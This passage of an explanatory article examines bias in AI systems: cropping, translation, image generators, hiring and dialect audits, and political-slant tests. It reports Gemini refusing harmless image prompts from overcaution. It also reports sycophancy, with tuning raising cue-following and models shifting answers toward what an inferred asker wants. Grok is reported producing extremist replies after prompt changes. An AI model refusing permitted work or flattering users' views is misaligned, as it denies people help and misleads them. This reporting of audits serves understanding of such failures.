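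Users had also complained that the tool cropped to women's bodies. In a sample of 100 photos of each sex, chosen because they were likely to show more than a face, it cropped away from the head in at most three. Those crops centred on details such as the number on a sports shirt.

#### Why small differences mattered

Always picking the highest score turns a slight preference into an absolute one. If one face in a photo scores 0.51 and another 0.49, every preview of that photo shows the first face. Yee and colleagues call this "argmax bias", after the mathematical term for choosing the option with the highest value. The advert auction has a similar effect when an advert with a value of $0.30 beats one with a value of $0.25. Twitter documented that its cropping system picked the highest score, but did not measure how much this added to the disparity.

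The researchers suggest, but have not confirmed, that some faces scored higher because the model favoured contrast. Most of the celebrity photos had dark backgrounds, against which light skin stands out. When the researchers scored each photo separately before comparing the results, the preference for white men over Black men reversed, while the preference for women over men remained. In a user's small experiment with plain white backgrounds, the system had also favoured Black faces. Both results fit the contrast explanation, but neither tests it fully, and the team did not examine whether the eye-tracking data was skewed.

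#### Letting people choose

Twitter could have kept the model and changed the rule. Picking a point at random, with higher-scoring points more likely to be picked, would sometimes show the second face, but the same photo might then appear with different crops. Averaging the high-scoring points might centre the preview on the empty space between two people. Yee and colleagues also argued that equal rates would not make automatic cropping harmless, because the meaning of a crop depends on the photo. Cutting a Black person out of a picture of software engineers conveys something different from cutting the same person out of a picture of criminals.

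The company concluded that how to crop an image is "a decision best made by people". In March 2021 it began testing a version of its phone apps that showed photos of standard proportions in full. In May it released the change to all users and let them preview photos before posting. Very long or wide photos remained a problem, since shrinking them to fit can make them unreadable.

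## Stereotypes learned from web text and images

Facebook's auction and Twitter's cropping tool each had a narrow goal. Language models and image generators are first trained for a broader one, which is to reproduce the text and pictures their makers collected, largely from the web. If that material contains stereotypes, a model that reproduces it well will learn them.

A language model begins by learning to guess the next word. Take the sentence "The nurse said that ___ was tired". The model gives every word it knows a probability, and training penalises it by −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. Suppose 100 passages like this one contain "she" 80 times and "he" 20 times, and nothing else in them helps the model to tell which is coming. If it gives "she" the probability *p* and "he" the rest, its average penalty is:

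−0.8 ln(*p*) − 0.2 ln(1 − *p*)

This is lowest at *p* = 0.8, so the model does best by learning the imbalance exactly. The calculation depends on how often people write "she" in such sentences, not on how many nurses are women.

If the product picks each word at random in proportion to its probability, it writes "she" 80% of the time. If it always picks the most likely word, it writes "she" every time, much as Twitter's tool always cropped to the highest-scoring face.

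Image generators learn from photos with captions. During training, software adds random noise to a photo, and the model learns to remove the noise using the caption as a guide. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and a user's prompt. The prompt "A photo of a nurse" doesn't specify the person's sex, but the picture has to show somebody, so the model relies on what photos with such captions usually showed.

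### Google Translate's pronouns

Turkish uses the same pronoun for "he" and "she", so an English translation has to add a sex that the original leaves out. Johnson (2018) reports in *Providing Gender-Specific Translations in Google Translate* that Google's own product translated the Turkish for "he/she is a doctor" into the masculine form and the Turkish for "he/she is a nurse" into the feminine. These outputs were biased because the software filled in the missing sex according to a stereotype.

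Google described the cause in general terms. Kuczmarski (2018) explains in *Reducing gender bias in Google Translate* that the software learned from hundreds of millions of existing translations on the web and gave one answer even when two were correct. Neither post gives pronoun counts for that data.

In December 2018 Google Translate began showing both feminine and masculine translations. According to The Tribune, the change first covered sentences and short phrases for Turkish and English, and single words from English into languages such as French and Spanish. The system used a detector of gender-neutral queries that took a lot of work to adapt to other languages. VentureBeat's *Google debuts AI in Google Translate that addresses gender bias* describes a 2020 replacement that didn't use the detector and added four language pairs.

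When a translation tool shows both the masculine and feminine translations, the model's learned odds no longer determine which one the user sees, even if the training text is still skewed. This works for a short sentence with two possible translations, but a chatbot writing a story about a doctor has to choose a pronoun, and the learned odds can still affect that choice.

### Stable Diffusion's occupations

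In 2023 Bloomberg reporters tested Stability AI's image generator, Stable Diffusion. They asked it for 300 faces for each of 14 jobs and for each of the terms "inmate", "drug dealer" and "terrorist". The reporters judged each person's gender by eye and sorted the faces by average skin colour, according to *Stable Biases*, an account by the education company DeepLearning.AI.

Women appeared in 7% of the model's pictures of doctors and 3% of those of judges, though they make up 39% of American doctors and 34% of judges. Only one picture of an engineer showed a woman, whereas 14% of American engineers are women. In four low-paid jobs, including cashier and housekeeper, women made up a larger share of the pictures than of the workforce. More than 80% of the "inmates" had skin in the three darkest of six categories.

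Bloomberg's team concluded that the model amplifies real-world stereotypes (Online Journalism Awards, *Uncovering bias in two leading AI systems*). The pictures were more skewed than the American workforce, but the prompts did not ask for Americans, and the reporters warned against comparing skin colour with statistics on race. Srinivasan (2024) similarly reports that Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and DALL-E 2 all showed larger gender and racial skews than labour statistics or Google's image results.

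### Did the model exaggerate its training data?

Comparing the model's output with the workforce cannot show whether the model exaggerated the skew in its training data, because photos on the web may already show too few female judges. *Amplification* in the stricter sense means that a model's output is more skewed than its training data. Researchers could check this for Stable Diffusion because its training data, LAION, is a public collection of web images and captions.

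Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, used this measure for each job:

*A* = |*G* − 50| − |*T* − 50|

*G* is the percentage of women in the generated pictures, and *T* is the percentage in the training photos whose captions mention the job. If 25% of the training photos of engineers show women but only 10% of the generated ones do, *A* is (50 − 10) − (50 − 25) = 15 points. Across 62 jobs and four prompts, *A* averaged 12.57 points, which looks like strong amplification.

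However, people write captions differently from prompts. Captions often state a person's gender, especially when it is unusual for the job. Among the training photos of mechanics, 68% of the captions for women revealed their gender, compared with 30% of those for men. Suppose 20 of 100 such photos show women. About six of the women's captions and 56 of the men's would leave gender out, so women would make up only 10% of the photos with those captions. A model that learned from these photos how to depict a mechanic when the prompt doesn't mention gender would show women 10% of the time. It would seem to have halved women's share, even though it had only reproduced their share of those photos.

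Seshadri and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with captions that were more like the prompts.

| What they compared with the generated pictures | Average amplification, in points |
|---|---|
| Photos from all captions that mention the job | 12.57 |
| Photos whose captions do not state gender | 8.66 |
| Photos whose captions most resemble the prompts | 6.76 |
| Photos that meet both conditions | 4.35 |
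| All the original photos, with their captions as the prompts | 0.68 |

About two-thirds of the apparent excess disappeared when the captions resembled the prompts and did not state gender. The last row is a lower bound because many of those captions specified which gender to draw. The figure was 2.05 for captions that did not. The remaining excess may come from subtler differences in wording, or from the separate model that Stable Diffusion uses to process prompts, whose training data is secret.

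Any single measure of the generator's bias also depends on the prompt. "A portrait photo of an attorney" produced mostly men, while "A photo of an attorney at work" produced mostly women. And even a model that doesn't amplify the skew in its training data can still produce a man nine times out of ten when someone asks for an engineer.

### How a counterfactual audit works

For most commercial language models, outsiders have to rely on counterfactual audits. If *X* is everything in the input except a group marker, and *a* and *a′* are two versions of that marker, an even-handed model satisfies:

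P(output = *y* | *X*, *a*) = P(output = *y* | *X*, *a′*) for every *y*

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) describes a large audit of this kind. The researchers started with profiles of fictitious candidates and made two versions of each, one with a name common among Black Americans and one with a name common among white Americans. Nothing else differed within a pair. They used many names because any single name may have associations of its own. They gave the model each profile with a real job advert and told it to act as a hiring manager and answer only "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. They tested four pairs for each of 6,006 adverts, or 24,024 pairs in total.

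Chatbots normally add some randomness to their answers, so the same prompt can get a "yes" one time and a "no" the next. An auditor can repeat each prompt many times and average the results, but Gao and colleagues turned the randomness off, so that each model always gave its most likely answer. This takes fewer queries but is less precise. A model with a 51% chance of answering "yes" for one name and a 49% chance for the other appears to treat them differently, while one with chances of 99% and 51% appears to treat them the same.

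Pairs in which both candidates get the same answer reveal no difference. The test therefore uses only *b*, the number of pairs in which the white-sounding name alone got a "yes", and *c*, the number in which the Black-sounding name alone did. McNemar's statistic is:

χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*)

A χ² value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. For GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model behind early versions of ChatGPT, *b* was 953 and *c* was 443, so χ² was about 186. The rate of "yes" answers was higher for white-sounding names by (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points. Because the four pairs for each advert are not independent, the researchers also resampled whole adverts, which gave a range of 1.82 to 2.43 points for the gap.

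The design has limits. A name also suggests education, income and citizenship, so the audit cannot isolate race. An average can hide preferences that cancel out, such as favouring women for nursing jobs and men for engineering jobs. The pairs are equally qualified by design, so the audit does not test whether the model can recognise a better candidate. Castleman (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, found that many models could not do this consistently. Most importantly, the audit varies only the names, so it misses any penalty attached to real applicants' schools, neighbourhoods or wording.

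### GPT-3.5 ranks résumés

In 2024, Bloomberg ran a counterfactual audit of GPT-3.5 and the newer GPT-4. Its reporters put names typical of Black, white, Hispanic and Asian men and women on eight nearly identical résumés. They shuffled the résumés, asked the model to rank them for a job, and repeated this 1,000 times for each of four jobs. If the names had no effect, each group would come first about 12.5% of the time. For a financial analyst job, GPT-3.5 put Asian women first 17.2% of the time and Black men 7.6%, according to Best of AI's *ChatGPT isn't free of racial bias in job hiring* (2024), a summary of a Business Insider report.

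With 1,000 rankings, chance alone would typically move a group's share by about one percentage point. Black men's share was almost five points too low, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Chance could plausibly explain some of the other results, such as Black women coming first in 11% of the rankings for a software engineer.

In *Refuting Bloomberg's analysis*, Lerner tested all of the published counts for statistical significance. GPT-3.5's preferences were significant for the financial analyst and the human resources specialist, but not for the software engineer or the retail manager. None of GPT-4's preferences were significant. Lerner, whose company connects engineers with employers, writes that the data contain no evidence of racial bias, but her own GPT-3.5 results contradict this. She acknowledges that a larger sample might reveal smaller gaps in GPT-4.

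The favoured group changed with the job. GPT-3.5 seldom ranked men first for the human resources job, in a field that mostly employs women. This fits the idea that the model had learned which groups usually hold which jobs, though Bloomberg could not inspect the training text. OpenAI replied that employers could remove names from résumés before giving them to the model, according to ZDNET's *4 ways AI is contributing to bias in the workplace*.

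### Prejudice against a dialect

Text without names can still contain clues to race, including the way a person writes. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, tested 12 versions of five language models on African American English, which many speakers in the speech recognition study used. The team paired 2,019 tweets in the dialect with translations into standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation begins "I am so happy". The team put each tweet into a prompt such as "a person who says … tends to be" and compared the probabilities the models gave to adjectives that might come next. It ran a second test on tweets that did not form pairs, and no prompt in either test mentioned race.

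The models linked the dialect with words such as "lazy", "stupid" and "dirty". These associations were more negative than any stereotypes of African Americans that psychologists had recorded in surveys since 1933. When the researchers asked about African Americans by name, the newer models gave favourable adjectives such as "brilliant".

The team then gave the models imaginary trials in which the defendant's tweet was the only evidence. The models convicted in 68.7% of cases when the tweet was in dialect and 62.1% when it was in standard English. For defendants already guilty of murder, they chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases with dialect tweets and 22.8% with standard English ones. No court decides cases this way, so the figures measure the strength of the association and do not predict verdicts. Tests with Appalachian English and with garbled text indicated that a general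 bias against non-standard writing could not explain the results.

The researchers compared GPT-3 with its successor GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had tuned using people's ratings of its answers, to examine the effect of post-training. On a scale from −2 to 2, the average favourability of the adjectives the models associated with African Americans rose from 0.22 to 1.05 when prompts named the group. For the dialect, it went from −1.15 to −1.03, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Hofmann and colleagues argue that both prejudices came from the web, and that companies filter out and train against only the open kind because raters recognise it. The comparison supports this explanation but doesn't prove it, because the two models may differ in other ways and nobody retrained one on text without mockery of the dialect. The newest model in the study dates from June 2023.

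### Care notes and medical answers

Some English councils use language models to summarise the records of people who receive social care. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) tested four openly available models on notes about 617 older people from one London borough. Rickman made a male and a female version of each note and had every model summarise both at six length settings, which produced 14,808 pairs of summaries.

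Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant difference between men and women on any measure, but Google's Gemma did. Gemma used "unable" 373 times for men and 276 times for women, and "disabled" 18 times for men and once for women. In one of its summaries, a man had gone into hospital with "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19". When the same note was about a woman, the summary mentioned a fall and "subsequent health complications". Gemma used about 5% more physical health terms for men. A check for invented diagnoses found only 18 across all the models, so the gap came mainly from details that Gemma left out of the women's summaries.

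The differences count as bias because councils allocate care by need, and the paired notes described identical needs. Gemma's summaries of men were more negative in tone, but the negative words described the men's illnesses. A test that measured only tone could have mistaken this for bias against men. Rickman did not measure whether social workers made different decisions. Llama 3 had tidied the notes and swapped the genders before the test, so it was summarising text in its own style, which may have improved its results. Both newer models date from 2024.

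This kind of swap also has to exclude some people. Rickman removed notes that mentioned domestic violence or a mastectomy, because changing the pronouns would not have produced a comparable person. In medicine, equal treatment of the sexes is sometimes the wrong standard. *Evaluation and Bias Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) instead compared the sex ratios in invented patient records with the real ones for 20 diseases. Llama 2's ratios were wrong for 18 and right only for preeclampsia and prostate cancer, which each affect one sex.

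Studies that look for bias in medical language models usually find it. A 2025 review, *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, reported that 15 of the 16 studies that looked for gender bias (93.7%) found it. This figure does not show how often medical chatbots give biased answers, because the studies covered different tasks and older models, and some set out to provoke failures. For example, *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care* (Akhras, Antaki and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o in July 2024 with questions designed to draw out bias, and three specialists rated the answers.

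### Hiring audits that point in different directions

Gao and colleagues tested 14 models, and only GPT-3.5 favoured white-sounding names. Of the 13 released since 2024, nine favoured Black-sounding names and four showed no significant gap. GPT-3.5 also favoured men, while ten of the 12 newer models with gender results favoured women and two showed no gap. The table shows five of the models; positive figures mean the model favoured white or male candidates.

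| Model | White minus Black, in points | Men minus women, in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | −0.03 (not significant) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 (not significant) | +0.11 (not significant) |

The largest racial gap among the newer models was 3.01 points, in Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B. In a 2022 field experiment, Kline, Rose and Walters sent employers more than 83,000 applications from invented candidates, and the employers contacted those with Black-sounding names 2.1 points less often. The models' preferences are therefore similar in size to those of human recruiters. If equally qualified people deserve the same answer, the reversed gaps are biases, just as GPT-3.5's gap is.

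The trend over time is less certain than the individual gaps, because GPT-3.5 is the only model from 2023. The panel also ends in April 2026 and includes many of the cheaper versions that companies sell. Studies with other designs have found larger or different gaps. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models realistic details about the employer, interview rates were up to 12 points higher for Black and female candidates. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* describes an experiment with about 361,000 invented résumés and five models, including GPT-3.5, in which the models favoured women but disadvantaged Black men.

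Keita and colleagues asked five models what job candidates should earn, rather than whether to interview them. They gave the models 2,484 résumés, each in 12 versions that differed in signs of gender and ethnicity. Each model answered once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the male versions got higher estimates, by 1.0% to 2.8%. Part of the gap came from descriptions the team had added, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. When the descriptions were the same, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as the expert. A model could therefore prefer women for interviews and still suggest paying them less.

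Many résumé search tools use a model to turn each résumé and job advert into a list of numbers, then rank the résumés by their similarity to the advert. When University of Washington researchers tested three models on this task in 2024, the models favoured white-associated names 85% of the time and women's names 11% of the time.

Evidence from real applicants also contrasts with the reversed gaps. Stanford University's *AI hiring tools show racial bias* (2026) reports on 4 million applications screened by an AI tool. For many vacancies, the tool recommended white candidates at higher rates than Black and Asian candidates. This is consistent with the name-swap audits because the applicants differed in work history and education as well as race. A tool that ignored names could still produce the gap through real differences in qualifications or through proxies for race.

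### Do models mirror their data?

The reversed gaps are hard to explain if a chatbot's bias simply mirrors its training data, as people often claim. If the web reflects human recruiters' preferences and models copy the web, newer models should favour white-sounding names, as GPT-3.5 did.

Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training pushed the models the other way. They point out that the models that favour Black-sounding names also tend to favour women, as one would expect if a single change had caused both. But they did not test any model before and after post-training, so this is a conjecture. The training text could also be responsible. It contains diversity policies and articles about discrimination as well as records of whom employers hired, and a model told to act as a hiring manager may draw on the policies and articles. Nobody has measured whether the models learned more from these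 or from the hiring records.

If post-training is the cause, it changed some outputs but not others. Human feedback improved what GPT-3.5 said about African Americans but not its responses to their dialect, and Yahia and colleagues found that post-training hardly changed a model's preference for stereotyped sentences. A company that checks only the outputs it has trained on could miss both the remaining stereotypes and any overcorrection. The same problem arises with image generators when companies rewrite users' prompts to make the pictures more diverse.

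Outsiders could test the conjecture by giving the same pairs of profiles to one model before and after post-training. Meta has published both versions of Llama-3.1-8B, the model with the strongest preference for Black-sounding names.

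## Instructions and tuning added by the company

Gao and colleagues suspect that post-training reversed the hiring preferences of newer chatbots. Post-training is one of several ways a company can change a trained model's output. The company may also give the model a system prompt, rewrite what users type before the model receives it, and filter requests or answers. Each of these can remove a bias, reverse it or add a new one.

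### How the layers work

Tuning changes the model itself. In the common method, raters compare several answers to the same prompt, and the company trains a second model, the *reward model*, to predict which answers they prefer. It then adjusts the chatbot so that its answers get high reward scores, with a penalty for moving far from its earlier behaviour. In theory, the best balance between the two changes the odds of answer 1 against answer 2 like this:

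new odds = old odds × exp[(*r*₁ − *r*₂) / β]

Here *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the reward scores and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model calls an unnamed doctor "he" rather than "she" with odds of 4:1. If the "she" answer scores higher by 1.39β, the odds become even. Nothing in the method stops the shift there, so if the "she" answer scores higher by 2.77β, the odds become 1:4 and the stereotype reverses.

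The result also depends on who the raters are. *Rejected Dialects* (2025), a study of reward models' bias against African American Language, notes that outsiders know little about the raters behind most datasets.

Tuning can also make a model more likely to agree with the user. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) compared saved versions of the open model OLMo-2. Before tuning, a misleading cue in the prompt changed 5.3% of the answers the model otherwise got right, compared with 57.7% after the first stage of tuning. These figures come from one family of models.

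The other layers leave the model unchanged, as when Google Photos blocked the label "gorilla". Companies disclose only some of what they add, and *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) points out that an outsider usually cannot tell which layer produced a given behaviour.

### DALL·E 2's hidden correction

A safety measure nearly skewed DALL·E 2, the image generator OpenAI released in 2022. The company filtered violent and sexual pictures out of the training data. It compared models trained with and without the filter and reported that filtering sometimes caused models to draw more men and fewer women. According to The Decoder, the filter had changed the frequency of the word "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%. OpenAI compensated by giving some of the remaining pictures more weight. If 86 of every 100 pictures of women survive a filter, for example, counting each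 one 1/0.86 ≈ 1.16 times restores their influence. Reweighting reduced both changes to about 1%.

The model still had the stereotypes it had learned from web pictures. In July 2022 OpenAI announced a technique, applied "at the system level", for prompts that describe a person without giving race or gender, such as "firefighter". After the change, users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds. OpenAI did not give the percentages, but the figure for the new images cannot exceed 100%, so at most about 8% of users said this of the old ones.

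OpenAI did not explain how the technique worked. On the day of the announcement, Max Woolf, a data scientist at BuzzFeed, began posting examples of the updated tool following his prompts less accurately than before, according to NBC News' *No quick fix*. Other users suspected that OpenAI was silently adding words for race or sex to their prompts. Some tested this by asking for a person holding a sign without specifying its text, and got signs that read "black" or "female". This is good evidence that OpenAI was adding words, so the mechanism counts as inferred, but the tests could not show how often OpenAI added them or how it chose them.

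Rewriting later became a more visible part of the product. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes the successor, built into ChatGPT, which expands a short request into a detailed description before the generator draws it. The think tank Brookings explains that this can diversify pictures by, for example, changing "a group of pedestrians" to "a diverse group of pedestrians".

### Gemini's historical pictures

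In February 2024 Google enabled its chatbot Gemini to generate pictures of people. Within three weeks users were sharing images of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and complaining that Gemini refused to draw white people, according to Gizmodo (2024). The pictures were biased because they misrepresented who took part in historical events, and the refusals were biased because they appeared to depend on the race requested. Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people on 22 February, and a senior vice president published an explanation the next day.

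Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, describes two failures. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because its users live all over the world, but had not allowed for prompts that "should clearly not show a range", and this oversight accounts for the Vikings. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless prompts.

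The first could happen under a simple hypothetical rule that adds one of four ethnicities at random whenever a prompt asks for a person without naming an ethnicity.

| Prompt | Ethnicity named? | What the rule does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a doctor" | No | Adds one at random | More varied doctors |
| "a white veterinarian" | Yes | Nothing | The picture requested |
| "a German soldier in 1943" | No | Adds one at random | Mostly false history |

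Suppose the generator draws a white doctor 90% of the time without the rule. The rule lowers that to 25%. For the soldier, the generator would nearly always have been right without the rule, but the rule makes three pictures in four wrong. If the product shows four pictures at once, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.25⁴, or 99.6%. The rule is applied as if neither prompt indicated ethnicity, although the date and the army in the second prompt nearly determine it.

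A better rule would also check whether the setting determines who should appear. That check requires historical knowledge and can err in both directions. The rule would still need a target demographic mix for the doctors. An equal split among four groups matches neither the medical profession nor the world's population, the reference OpenAI had named for DALL·E 2.

Google did not publish its instructions, its tuning data, its test results or the rate of either failure. "Tuning" could mean that it had retrained the model, or that it rewrote users' prompts, as OpenAI seemed to do. A news report, *Google says its AI image-generator would sometimes 'overcompensate' for diversity*, called the account a "partial explanation". Only Google has documented the general cause, an attempt at diversity without exceptions, and the exact mechanism is still conjecture. Google restored the generation of pictures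 of people in August 2024 with a newer generator, Imagen 3, at first for paying subscribers.

### Grok in May and July 2025

Elon Musk's company xAI runs the chatbot Grok on his social network X. In February 2025, Grok briefly blocked results saying that Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI cofounder blamed a prompt change made by an employee who had come from OpenAI (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*).

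On 14 May Grok began answering unrelated questions, including one about a picture of a dog, with passages about "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory. xAI said in a statement quoted by Gizmodo that someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt at about 3:15 that morning, which "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that xAI restored the old prompt, promised stricter reviews and round-the-clock monitoring, and began publishing its system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub.

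xAI never released the offending text or named the person. Grok produced what it presented as the instruction, but chatbots can invent such things. The sudden start and the fixed subject fit xAI's account, but the company is the only source for it.

Publishing the prompts did not reveal every control over Grok. In tests that April, Grok no longer repeated its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder conjectures that xAI had altered the model through further tuning or some other means.

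#### "MechaHitler"

According to *xAI updated Grok to be more 'politically incorrect'*, xAI added lines to Grok's public prompt on 6 July instructing it to assume that media viewpoints are biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. Two days later Grok praised Hitler, posted antisemitic replies and called itself "MechaHitler".

Many people blamed the new lines, but xAI blamed a set of retired instructions. In the statement reproduced in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), it said that an update late on 7 July had brought them back and that they stayed live for 16 hours. Its engineers ran *ablations*, experiments that remove parts of a system to see which part matters, and singled out three instructions. Grok was to tell it like it is and not fear offending politically correct people, to reflect the tone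 and context of a post, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. The company said these instructions led Grok to continue in the same vein when it replied in a thread of extremist posts. Users had once steered Microsoft's chatbot Tay in much the same way. xAI deleted the old code, restructured the system and published the new prompt.

An ablation is the right kind of experiment for this question, but xAI published no ablation results. Outsiders could read the prompt lines from 6 July but not the code that had restored the old instructions, so they could not tell how much each contributed. On 15 July, xAI brought back a prompt permitting "politically incorrect" answers, which suggests that it did not consider that permission the main cause.

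The public prompts allowed one good outside test. The New York Times asked Grok 41 survey questions under the system prompts that xAI had used at different times, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. By 11 July, the changes had moved more than half the answers to the right, mostly on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mainly on social issues such as abortion, according to FlowingData (2025). A business version without these instructions gave more neutral answers. The results suggest that the prompt shifted Grok's politics, though unevenly.

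Also in July, users noticed that Grok 4, the new version, looked up Musk's opinions before answering contentious questions. The Decoder found no instruction to do this in the official prompt. xAI said, as quoted by the programmer Willison (2025), that a question such as "What do you think?" led the model to search for what xAI or Musk had said. The company added a line to the prompt requiring independent analysis.

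### How companies measure political slant

Grok's makers were trying to change its politics, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic say they want their chatbots to be politically neutral. By that standard, an answer is biased if it favours one side of a question on which reasonable people disagree.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 prompts, five on each of 100 topics, ranging from "liberal charged" through neutral to "conservative charged". GPT-5 grades each answer from 0 to 1, with 1 the most biased, for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as its own, covering one side more fully, and refusing without good reason. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored up to 0.138 and 0.107, and GPT-5's scores were about 30% lower. Answers to strongly worded liberal prompts were the least neutral.

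OpenAI also estimates that under 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That total includes responses on non-political subjects, such as recipes and computer code. If 1% of responses dealt with politics, up to 1% of those could show signs of bias under this estimate.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of prompts, such as requests to defend Democratic and Republican health policies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judges whether the two answers are equally helpful, detailed and well supported. Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97% of pairs, Grok 4 in 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94%, GPT-5 in 89% and Meta's Llama 4 in 66%.

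In both tests the company defines good behaviour, trains its models towards that definition and grades them with one of its own models. The critique *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* points out that OpenAI does not specify who wrote its prompts. Anthropic published its prompts and grading instructions, and checked Claude's judgements against GPT-5's. The two models agreed on 92% of pairs, compared with 85% agreement among human graders in a similar exercise. But agreement between models does not prove that their judgements are right. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer sounded helpful but had not done what the prompt asked.

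The set-up may also have favoured Claude. Anthropic ran it with a system prompt that asks for political balance, but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without one. The company acknowledges that system prompts can noticeably change the scores.

### What independent tests find

A model can help both sides equally when asked and still take one side when the user doesn't specify a side. The Washington Post tested for this in June 2026. For *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, Schaul (2026) asked six models more than two dozen questions, requested answers of at most 30 words, and recorded whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. The table shows the results, as reported in The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, beside earlier models' scores on Anthropic's test.

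| Developer | Even-handed pairs, Anthropic's test (2025) | Answers with only left-leaning arguments, the Post's test (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 97% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 7% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| xAI | 96% (Grok 4) | 40% (Grok 4.3) |
| Anthropic | 95% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 43% (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| OpenAI | 89% (GPT-5) | 80% (GPT-5.5) |

Even Arya, a model that the right-wing site Gab advertises as conservative, gave only left-leaning arguments in half its answers. OpenAI could not replicate the findings, and Anthropic objected that people rarely use its products this way. The objection has some merit because 30 words leave little room for a second side, but Gemini still gave both sides in 93% of its answers. The Post replaced the companies' system prompts with its own, so the slant it found probably came from training or tuning.

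A model's apparent political leaning can also depend on the kind of question it is asked. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave models a Swiss election questionnaire and then had them vote on 48 past referenda. On the questionnaire, eight leading models agreed with the left-wing Social Democrats 4 points more often than with the centrist party Die Mitte. On the referenda, they agreed with Die Mitte 22 points more often. Grok voted no on 45 of the 48, whether the proposal was progressive or conservative. Some models may have learned the referendum results in training.

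Answers also depend on who seems to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) put 500 divisive survey questions to six models in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*. With no information about the asker, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 70–77% of questions. That share fell to 14–43% when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican and rose to 85–93% when the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat. When asked which answer the unidentified asker wanted to hear, the models picked the Democratic one 75% of the time. Part of the measured slant may therefore come from models agreeing with a researcher they infer is left-leaning.

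Timoneda looked for the same effect in 7,500 longer conversations, in which scripted users revealed their views in small talk before asking a question. On abortion, GPT-5.5 shifted towards each user's side, and Google's open model Gemma refused to take a position with anyone. Claude took a position 35% of the time with strongly conservative users and almost never with others, while Grok moved only towards conservatives. An earlier version of Grok had also moved towards liberals. Grok's average position hardly changed between the two versions, so a single score for slant would not have shown the difference.

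The evidence that tuning causes the leftward slant is mixed. Barmettler cites research in which untuned models were near the centre and tuning moved them left. But *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) compared three models before and after tuning, and found small or moderate effects on most questions and reversals on a few. It is reasonable to infer that tuning causes part of the slant, but nobody has shown how much comes from the training text.

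### Is there a neutral setting?

American conservatives have complained about this slant for years. Fox News reported that the Media Research Center, a right-leaning group, argues that chatbots rely on left-wing media. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order against "woke AI" in the federal government, which requires the language models that agencies buy to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". It cites a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, evidently Gemini. The Post's results support the complaint about slant, at least for short answers, and Google admitted the errors in Gemini's pictures.

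Critics on the other side fear that companies will tilt their products to please the administration. The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* makes this charge about a training principle under which Claude should respect traditional values alongside progressive views. Anthropic says it has trained models on such principles since early 2024, before Trump returned to office. The charge fits Grok better, since researchers at Brookings tested seven chatbots and found that only Grok had changed noticeably as Washington's politics shifted.

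Many scholars quoted by Schaul argue that no setting is neutral, because a middle position is still a position and tends to help the stronger side. Gemini gave a balanced answer even on whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources, and it was the only model to offer an argument in favour. Ceren Budak of the University of Michigan worries more about harm to vulnerable people than about neutrality.

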